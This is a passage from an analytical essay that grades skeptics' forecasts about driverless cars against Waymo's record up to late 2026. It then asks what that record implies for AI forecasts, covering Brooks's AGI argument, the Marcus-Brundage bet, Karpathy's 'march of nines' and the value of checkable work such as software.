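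Maps go out of date, though, as Brooks explained in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (June 2017). When construction blocked the only legal way out of his one-way street, he had to drive the wrong way. An empty car in the same position would have to break the law or wait.

Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 was similar. In May a passenger complained that his car had "blasted through cones." Waymo then carried out a recall to improve how its software handled road closures and construction (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). Three cars still entered the closed stretch of Highway 101 that autumn. California's DMV said this happened despite earlier corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Koopman warns that retraining may not fix an edge case even after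 engineers have identified it. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses.

A driverless car that detects a situation it can't handle can usually stop, which avoids many possible collisions but can inconvenience other drivers. On November 18, 2026, water spouting from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). The company suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Stopping works less well on a freeway, where the cars behind are traveling much faster.

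The car can also ask a person for help. For this to work, Koopman writes, the car has to detect when it needs help. The remote assistant has to understand the scene, have the time and means to solve the problem, and avoid mistakes the car cannot catch. Detecting the need for help is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. For example, a car that drives through a row of cones has probably not detected a problem.

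The technology writer Brad Templeton foresaw most of this in a comment on Brooks's 2017 essay. He predicted that companies would put every odd event into a simulator and test a thousand variations of it. They would also keep empty cars off difficult roads, and a car that got stuck would call a control center.

These methods have worked well enough for a taxi service on city streets. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that edge cases make the cars unacceptably dangerous there. Waymo's record shows less about deaths. Shladover put human drivers' rate at one fatal crash in 3.3 million hours, or about 100 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over Waymo's 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Koopman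 thinks catching enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk will easily take another decade, if companies can do it at all.

### Shladover's obstacles

Shladover opened his 2016 article with a half-joking list of everyday things that computers would find hard.

| Obstacle | December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Left turns across traffic | Handled | Millions of taxi rides a quarter in California cities |
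| Pedestrians who run into the road | Handled, with some failures | Service in dense cities with few injuries |
| Changing road surfaces | Partly handled | Cars drive in rain, but floods stop the service |
| Traffic police and crossing guards | Partly handled | A car tried to pass highway patrol officers |
| Emergency vehicles | Partly handled | California wants further proof |
| Snow and ice | Open | No full winter of public service in a snowy city |

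The evidence on left turns is indirect. A taxi could avoid some of them by taking a longer route, but a taxi that could never turn left across traffic would be of little use in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

Waymo's service is now largest in the kind of crowded city where Shladover expected pedestrians to cause the most trouble. Its cars still make serious mistakes, and ABC News reported a federal investigation after one struck a child near an elementary school. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* raises the separate question of how much performance the cars would have to give up to share streets with people who step off the curb without thinking. A low injury rate doesn't settle that, because a very hesitant car could be safe and still annoy the drivers behind it.

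Police signals are hard for driverless cars for reasons Brooks described in 2017. An officer clearing a jam may signal to several drivers within a few seconds to show the order in which they should go. The car also has to judge whether the person waving has any authority. According to ABC News, Waymo must show the California DMV that its cars can respond safely to emergency vehicles and construction zones before it can use the state's freeways again.

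Snow is the clearest case where Shladover's doubt still stands. By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. A year later it began driverless tests in Detroit, as Kast and Grainer reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026), but it had not opened to the public there. Waymo also plans to decide when to run its cars based on local conditions. It could therefore operate in a snowy city for years without solving the problem of driving in snow, by suspending service whenever it snows.

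Shladover was less accurate about why these tasks would take so long. He doubted that machine learning would help, partly because two identical cars would learn from different experiences and behave differently after a year. Waymo avoids this by using one driving system in all its cities. He also ruled out the expensive backup systems found in aircraft, because ordinary people had to be able to afford the car. But a taxi company can spread the cost of a car over thousands of rides. The taxis Chuang saw in Denver had more than a dozen cameras, plus laser sensors.

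Shladover also argued that testers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, or even billions, to show that a car was safe, which he considered completely impractical. Waymo has now driven that far, but it opened its service near Phoenix long before then. It gathered much of the evidence while carrying passengers, which Shladover apparently didn't expect anyone to allow.

### Roads that didn't have to change

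In 2018 Brooks expected driverless cars to need special lanes, marked pick-up points and districts closed to human drivers, just as the first automobiles had needed paved roads and new arrangements for fuel and repairs. He rejected the popular idea that driverless cars would simply replace ordinary ones on the same roads.

A reader objected that phones had changed enormously in about three decades. Brooks answered that new phone networks could grow alongside the old ones, whereas space in a city is fixed. Any street given to driverless cars would have to be taken from someone else, and each city would have to fight over it separately, which he expected to be ugly and slow.

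Brooks was right about the politics, since no city has closed a district to human drivers to make way for driverless taxis. But the taxis have not needed such districts, and they share ordinary streets with human drivers. On Chuang's test ride in Denver, the car obeyed stop signs, waited for pedestrians and found a legal place to park. Zoox's fixed stops in Las Vegas come closest to the marked pick-up points he had in mind.

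Shladover made a similar mistake. He expected separate lanes for buses and trucks, garages that excluded pedestrians, and freeway sections that might have refuges for cars with problems. Both men saw that the first driverless cars would need an easier environment, but assumed that somebody would have to build one. Waymo instead chose the easier parts of existing cities, so it didn't have to wait for construction or persuade a city to give up road space.

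Brooks had come close to this idea. In the same 2018 post, he expected early services to be limited to certain cities, areas, hours and weather, which describes Cruise's night service in San Francisco well. But he thought the cars would also need to be separated from human drivers.

Streets may still change as the fleets grow. Waymo got into trouble with San Francisco over its cars' role in traffic jams that lasted for hours on July 4, 2026, as crowds gathered to watch fireworks. If such jams keep happening, a city might decide that it wants marked stops after all.

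### Slow deployment

In August 2026, Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build within a year. A well-engineered software product typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale. Once a laboratory method works, improvements may arrive every six months or so, and people wrongly expect everything that follows to move at the same pace.

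Driverless cars are one of Brooks's examples. He first attended a talk about one in 1987. The idea began to seem practical to a wider public only in 2007, after a race for driverless cars organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Brooks rode in a Google car in 2012 and in a Waymo the night before he wrote the essay. The Waymo left him somewhere other than his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

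Copying software costs almost nothing, but companies have to manufacture, maintain and support every additional taxi. In 2018 Brooks also listed regulation, legal liability and the price of sensors as reasons for delay. The industry had received over $100 billion by August 2023, according to Marcus, but money alone didn't remove these obstacles.

The history fits Brooks's argument about mass adoption very well. Waymo's public launch came 33 years after the talk he attended, and six years later only about one American vehicle in 70,000 was a Waymo taxi. Waymo nearly tripled the number of cities it served in 2026, but it gave only 50 percent more rides in California in September than a year earlier. Regulators caused some of the delay, as in Washington, DC, and so did Waymo's own caution. Waymo offered freeway rides in just five of its 13 operating areas before the November halt, as Aguilar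 Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It had not yet begun driverless tests on Dallas's freeways when it opened its service there to everyone in August.

The argument is much less useful for predicting when a first service will appear. A taxi service in one part of one city needs a few hundred cars and one state's permission, which is far from mass adoption. Yet in 2018 Brooks used the slow spread of IPv6 to support his whole list of dates, including the one for a first service with arbitrary stops. By the standards of his 2026 essay, he had confused two of the time scales himself. He could answer that he was predicting sustainable businesses, which take longer to develop than working cars.

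It is also hard to get a date from the argument. Twenty years from Waymo's launch near Phoenix is 2040, but someone who thinks a solidly engineered product arrived only in 2024 would say 2044, and hardware is supposed to take longer than twenty years. Brooks also chose slow examples. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he used one of his own inventions, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. When a reader of the 2026 essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that everyone makes the mistake of thinking "this time is different." He may be right, but a list of slow technologies can't show how common fast ones are.

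### A smaller job than the one they doubted

Most of the skeptics' arguments were about a car that could drive anywhere. Marcus objected to expanding to "driving everywhere all the time" without a solution to edge cases. Shladover's date of 2075 was for cars that could handle every situation. Brooks tested the idea against the narrow streets of Cambridgeport and suspected that people would end up wanting cars as intelligent as humans. All three may prove right about such a car. A taxi company can use a much less capable one, because it can refuse a trip, leave out a neighborhood or close for a storm.

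In 2017 Templeton wrote to Brooks that the number of situations that defeat the software only has to get small enough to deploy the cars, not reach zero, since human drivers also fail in strange situations. Brooks replied that difficult streets were impossible to avoid in Cambridgeport, where he lived, so by Templeton's argument his neighborhood would get no driverless cars, as he had been saying. That was a good answer about Cambridgeport. But about six months later Brooks also ruled out, until 2032, a taxi service with arbitrary stops "even in a restricted geographical area", and a restricted area could exclude Cambridgeport.

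Shladover is a partial exception. He wrote that limiting the situations a car must handle makes the car much more feasible, and he expected Level 4 cars within a decade for that reason. But he didn't think the situations on ordinary city streets could be limited enough.

Skeptics reply that this lesser service is not what the companies promised. In July 2026, Brooks counted three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer support staff, remote agents who advise the software, and gig workers who shut doors. He contrasted the cars with his company Robust AI's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators. However, warehouse workers can take hold of those robots and redirect them, so the robots also get human help.

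The reply is a fair complaint about what executives promised but a weaker defense of Brooks's own forecasts, because he had expected remote help himself. When a reader of the 2017 essay suggested that human drivers in a control center could take over whenever an Uber met something unexpected, Brooks guessed that this "will be part of the solution" and called it "a tried and true mechanism." He had visited a center in Pittsburgh where operators rescued hospital delivery robots in the same way. He objected that the wireless networks and regulations would not be ready in more than a few places by 2020.

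The skeptics also doubt that a limited service can be profitable. Koopman asks whether companies can operate with few enough remote assistants to be economically viable. At Waymo's staffing levels, the assistants' wages look like a small part of the cost, but a limited service has other expenses. When Waymo closes for a storm, it still has to pay for its idle fleet. Its rapid expansion doesn't show that it has solved this problem, since a company with a rich parent can keep adding cities while it loses money. Cruise was planning to enter new cities in the summer of 2023, but its parent, General Motors, stopped funding its taxi business the following year.

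## What the record says about AI forecasts

### From driving to AGI

In May 2019 Brooks used driverless cars to argue about a much larger subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Brooks reasoned that AGI would have to be able to drive, since people can, so it could not come before a car that drives as well as a person. He then quoted Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and was now running Aurora, another driverless-vehicle company. Urmson expected driverless cars to join the traffic slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years." Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away. Written as an inequality, his argument is

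year of AGI ≥ year of human-level driving ≥ 2019 + 30 = 2049.

An AGI would be able to drive if AGI means what Brooks took it to mean. A reader suggested that driving might be a kind of reflex, which an AGI built differently from a brain could lack. Brooks answered that a system unable to do something people can learn to do is not as general as a person, which is true, but only by definition.

The evidence for the date is much weaker. Another reader collected fuller quotations from Urmson. In one interview, Urmson said that small-scale deployments would come within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. In another, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles on the road within five years. Brooks accused the reader of "mining words" and insisted that Urmson meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, with limited services as steps toward it.

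The reader had the better argument. None of the quotations mentions Level 5, and a phase-in is a period of adoption. Brooks's argument depends on the year when a car can first drive anywhere a person can, which may come decades before such cars fill the roads. If a company built that car in 2035, owners could still be replacing their old cars in the 2050s. Urmson would then be right about the phase-in, but the earliest possible date for AGI would be 2035. In Brooks's defense, a service has to become more capable as it spreads from easy cities to hard ones, so adoption partly depends on capability.

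Urmson's dates were also not always reliable. He had once hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a license. In 2019 he correctly predicted small deployments within five years, but he was far too optimistic about the number of cars, since even Waymo had only a few thousand in the United States seven years later. Brooks wrote that if Urmson says it is hard, "then we know that it is hard." Urmson's experience made him credible about the difficulty, but it gave little reason to settle on 2049.

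Brooks then drew a conclusion that doesn't follow from his own figures. He wrote that the experts in a book of interviews by Martin Ford were on average "wildly optimistic" about AGI. Eighteen people had given Ford a date, and the average was about 2099, which is 30 years after the end of Urmson's range. Brooks was one of the 18 and had said 2200. Without him, the other 17 still averaged

(18 × 2099 − 2200) / 17 ≈ 2093.

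A rule that AGI can't come before 2049, or even 2069, contradicts Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 but not an average forecast in the 2090s. Brooks believed that driving was "a very low bound" on AGI, but he didn't estimate how much longer AGI would take. He later moved his own date to 2300. He told a reader that he chose it to illustrate the "absolute inanity" of predicting when people will understand intelligence, so it would be unfair to grade it as a forecast.

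### Systems that cannot drive

No Level 5 car exists yet, so events have not contradicted the claim that AGI cannot arrive before one does. But the claim applies only to a system with every human ability, so it sets no limit on one that excels at mathematics or software but cannot park a car.

Such systems produced major results in 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved his conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). GitHub used AI to rebuild the program that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and estimated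 that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026).

Both of these results happened in 2026, even if Level 5 cars don't arrive until 2060. This matters because Brooks also used his argument to question whether AI could threaten humanity any time soon. That argument would support his doubt only if an AI needed every human ability, including driving, before it could do serious harm.

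Marcus ranked the two kinds of work the same way as Brooks, writing in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* that Nobel-caliber science is "a lot harder than driving." That is plainly true for people, but AI researchers have long observed that seeing and moving, which people do without effort, can be harder for machines than work that people find difficult. They call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Christiano relied on it in 2023 when he wrote that driving could easily be as hard for AI as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 supports him, but it is weaker evidence about laboratory science, where somebody still has to run the experiments.

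### Brooks's forecasts about AI and robots

Some of the people who doubted driverless cars also made dated forecasts about AI, and grading those is a more direct test than any analogy with cars. Brooks made the most. His January 2018 list includes a table on robotics and AI, which he wrote when the field was excited about deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. The verdicts below are for December 2026. Those on robots rely on what Brooks reported in January and added in his summer review, so they are less independent than the verdicts on his car forecasts.

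| Forecast | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Too easy to count for much |
| Generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right, if large language models are "beyond" deep learning |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | "Too optimistic" according to Brooks, but arguably on time |
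| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Right on the demo, and very likely on deployment |
| Robot that gets around almost any American home | Lab demo NET 2026, products NET 2030 and NET 2035 | Right on the demo, unless four-legged robots count |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Very likely right |
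| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

The forecast of the end of deep learning concerned press coverage, so a few skeptical articles would make it true regardless of progress in research. Anyone who read it as a forecast about the technology would have been badly wrong, because the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are deep neural networks. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and Brooks describes them as networks of the older kind with many more layers.

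The "next big thing" is Brooks's best forecast on the list, because he named a window and it could have come before or after. He also predicted that researchers would already have published papers on whatever it turned out to be. The key paper on language models, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea the big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic logic.

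The forecast was also a close call. ChatGPT was already "in the public mind in December 2022," as Brooks put it, so a strict grader could say that the next big thing beyond deep learning arrived a month before his earliest date. Another could say that it hasn't arrived, because language models are a form of deep learning.

Brooks graded his own forecast about conversational agents harshly. He had predicted deployed systems in 2025, without saying whether he meant "no earlier than" (NET) or "by" (BY) that year. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because language models lacked a proper memory of past events. But by then popular chatbots could save notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Whether that counts as "long term context" is a matter of degree, and a lenient grader could call the forecast exactly right.

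He was easier on himself about home robots. His 2018 forecast required only a robot that can navigate a home with steps, clutter and narrow paths between furniture. In 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated one, but he excluded small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and useful only for scrambling about. Neither objection is in the original wording. As with remote help for taxis, he added a condition that makes it harder for an early arrival to prove a NET date wrong. He might not need it here, since he also reports that four-legged robots slip, are wider than people and can't open unfamiliar doors, so they would probably fail in "just about any US home".

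Robots as a group are doing even worse than Brooks expected. In 2018 he hoped to see doorstep delivery demonstrated by about now, but in 2026 he found nothing close. He now says he was also "way too optimistic" in expecting governments to pay for basic research on care robots once they noticed how many people were growing old. In packing and warehouse work, suction grippers have improved a lot at picking objects out of jumbled piles, but robot hands with fingers have barely advanced.

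None of the forecasts on Brooks's list is about AI that writes programs or proves theorems, so his good record on robots can't show how well he would have predicted the abilities that grew fastest. His later writing suggests he would have been too cautious. In January 2026 he described coding assistants as "real progress" in a "narrow use field," and added that constraining language models makes them better, but more training doesn't necessarily do so. His reason, given in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, is that the tasks people want AI to do are full of special cases that more computing power won't remove.

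The idea of a box describes driverless taxis well, since Waymo succeeded by limiting where and when its cars drive. It also partly describes programming, because programmers' tests reject much of the bad code before anyone uses it. But better models also mattered a lot. The Copilot rewrite was a large job in a field that Brooks had called narrow eleven months earlier.

### A bet on the end of 2027

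Marcus made a more precise AI forecast on December 30, 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: following the plot of a new film, understanding a new novel, writing an accurate short biography or obituary, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and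 translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI does all six easier tasks, Brundage still needs two of the hardest four.

He also gave long odds. Brundage stakes $20,000 against $2,000 from Marcus, so he needs a chance of winning above

20,000 / 22,000 = 91 percent

for the bet to be worth taking. Forecasters did not share that confidence. Around January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17 percent, based on 54 forecasters. The odds don't show what Marcus believed, as the two men point out, because anyone who thought Brundage had less than a 91 percent chance should have been glad to take his side. Each man has also promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

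Marcus made a shorter-range forecast about the same tasks for 2025, predicting with high confidence that no single system would do more than four of them. At the end of that year, he judged that he had been right and that perhaps no system had done any. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

A year later, the outcome of the bet is harder to predict. GitHub's rewrite was 80 times longer than the coding task requires, and the AI bill of about $120,000 is well within the million dollars of computing that the bet allows for each task. But the engineers had expert supervision and an existing program to copy. The work also took one engineer most of 15 weeks, while the bet allows ten person-weeks. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a strong candidate for the discovery task, though the judges will have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, can be "Nobel-caliber".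 Judging the books and screenplays depends on taste, and if the judges reject both, Brundage must win every other task.

Marcus and Brundage's terms exclude tasks that require physical action, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because hardware progress is so unpredictable. This exclusion bears directly on Brooks's argument. The two still agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. So Marcus, who doubted driverless cars for years, was willing to treat a system as general without testing whether it could drive.

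### Why the delays might carry over

Marcus saw driving as one example of a broader weakness in machine learning. After writing in August 2023 about the rare situations that defeat driverless cars, he predicted similar trouble for automated doctors, all-purpose virtual assistants and home robots, "probably for years to come." In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he blames difficulty with unusual cases for both the trouble with driverless cars and failures of high-level reasoning.

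If the same weakness explains the failures in both driving and reasoning, the two should improve together, and they haven't. In the autumn of 2026 Waymo's cars were still entering a closed stretch of freeway, months after an AI model had disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years. No training example could have contained the answer. Marcus could reply that mathematicians see only the attempt that worked. A model can fail many times in bizarre ways and still produce one correct proof, whereas a taxi carries passengers during its failures too. The reply would be fair, but it would limit his argument to work in which every attempt counts.

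In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. This flaw affected ordinary patients as well as strange cases, so it supports caution about medical AI more than it supports Marcus's explanation.

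Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, drew the comparison with driving from experience, having led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said people should expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and Karpathy meant ones that could do the work of an employee or an intern. Agents at the time still lacked abilities such as learning continually on the job.

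Karpathy explains the slowness of self-driving as a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and each additional nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, takes about as much work as the first. He thought his team had achieved two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, a system that starts at 90 percent would need about seven to ten years to reach 99.999 percent.

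He thought serious software had the same problem, because one mistake could leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel raised the usual objection that human drivers make a mistake only about every seven years, a standard that few other jobs impose. But Patel also noted that a coding agent would produce seven years' worth of human output in far less time, so an agent as careful as a person would make serious mistakes much more often than a person does.

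Patel also had a better objection. He argued that much of the decade spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI systems acquire from their general training. Moving such a system into a new line of work might therefore be more like taking a working driverless taxi to another city than developing the first one. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that ability the newer systems get without extra work, but he conceded that software is far easier to change and copy than physical things.

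The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slow process by which people and organizations change how they work. They use driving as an example of how safety slows product development. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing itself and surpassed every human within hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, and that driving supplied better data. The loop took more than two decades because companies could expand each round of testing only as far as was safe.

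"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. As evidence, it cites about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including who will commit a crime, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. The essay is less reliable on software. It said AI's effect on real engineering work appeared modest, which was reasonable in 2025 but out of date by 2026.

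### Work that can be checked and redone

Responding to the argument from driving in 2023, Christiano conceded his dozen lost bets but thought driving was a poor model for most jobs, because it is mostly easy and the main challenge is to avoid failing in rare hard moments. Software engineers write tests and can think carefully before they commit to anything. In many other jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as dangers. He therefore saw little reason to expect reliability problems to hold software back as much as they had held back cars.

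A small calculation shows how much checking can help. Suppose an AI gets a task right only half the time, but a test passes every correct answer and only 1 percent of wrong ones. The AI keeps trying until an answer passes. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99,

and it takes about two tries on average. The test has supplied a gain that, by Karpathy's estimate, took Tesla years of engineering. A car can't make a left turn twice and keep the better one, except in a simulator.

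The calculation depends on a good test, and tests are worst at catching the kind of mistake that worried Karpathy. A program can do everything its owner asked and still have a security hole that nobody thought to look for. Mathematics has an advantage here because experts can check each step of a proof, and it doesn't matter how many bad proofs came before it.

Karpathy's own work soon gave some support to Christiano's view. In December 2025 he noticed that he was writing 20 percent of his code and delegating 80 percent to agents, the reverse of his earlier habit. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he doubted he had typed a line of code since. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026), he describes giving an agent a video dashboard task that would have taken a weekend, which it finished in 30 minutes. He attributed the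 change to better models that could stay on task longer.

Karpathy's reversal was less complete than some of the coverage made it look. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026) contrasts the change with his skepticism three months before, but in October he had already called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. He had predicted that agents able to replace an employee would take a decade, which doesn't end until 2035. He was wrong, at most, about how soon one part of that job would change, the part where a programmer can run the result and see whether it works.

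Christiano's other reason was that the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had been more doubtful than he was, and turned out to be right, while the AI researchers he most respected were more optimistic than he was. He gave about a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts would, and those researchers thought 30 percent was too low. If insiders know about obstacles that outsiders miss, their optimism about AI deserves some of the weight that their pessimism about cars deserved.

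One problem with this evidence is that people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to work on it. Christiano also chose whom to respect. But people who work on driverless cars presumably had faith in them too, and they were skeptical anyway. More importantly, the car engineers knew exactly what they were trying to build and could list the situations in which it failed. Nobody has such a list for AGI, so AI researchers may be optimistic partly because they haven't yet run into the obstacles.

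The lost bets made Christiano more cautious about AI too, but not enough to take his estimate below 30 percent.

### Ability, reliability and use

Forecasts about AI, like those about driverless cars, tend not to distinguish between when a system first does something, when it does it dependably, and when it comes into wide use. For driverless taxis, these events were years apart. Karpathy remembers a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Google car in about 2014. The first service for the public began in 2020, and driverless taxis were still rare on American roads in 2026.

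The skeptics' record with cars is almost no evidence of how well they can predict when a machine will first succeed at something new. Cars had been driving themselves in demonstrations since the 1980s, and nearly all the skeptical claims that have come due were about services, sales or the number of cities. The skeptics did well on those claims, but their forecasts of Level 5, which would test whether they can predict a new ability, are still open. Even forecasters who follow AI closely have found this difficult. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* concluded in March 2026 that a forecast about software agents for the end of the year was already too low.

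The driving record is much better evidence about reliability when a failure does harm before anyone can correct it. Software shows the same gap between occasional and dependable success. Of 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to the March post. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts an even wider gap by the end of 2026. It predicts that, if the results are easy to check, AI will succeed half the time on programming jobs that would take a person years or even decades, but nine times in ten only on jobs that would take a person hours or days.

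A company can already use AI for the longer jobs if it can check the work, but only for the shorter ones if it must trust each result, as a taxi passenger does. The skeptics' experience with cars is therefore more relevant to an AI that prescribes drugs unsupervised than to one that drafts code for an engineer to test, even if both run on the same model.

How soon a technology comes into wide use depends on what has to change besides the software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. No car has spread that fast, because someone has to build each one and a regulator has to allow it on the road. But reorganizing an office around a chatbot is also much slower than trying one, and Brooks has that slower change in mind when he says that people wrongly expect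 adoption to just happen. The record with cars supports his general point, but it isn't enough to predict whether offices will take five years or thirty.

Household robots are the closest comparison to driverless cars. The chief executive of one company has predicted that 10 percent of American homes, or about 13 million, will have humanoid robots by 2030. Waymo took more than five years of public service to reach 4,000 cars in the United States, and the forecast would require more than 3,000 times as many robots. They would have to work safely around children and old people. A taxi in trouble can usually stop, but a two-legged robot that cuts its power may fall on someone. Brooks reports that people remotely control these robots when they handle objects in live demonstrations, and that the companies plan to use remote control in customers' homes too. Several industry leaders tried to lower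 expectations at the end of 2025.
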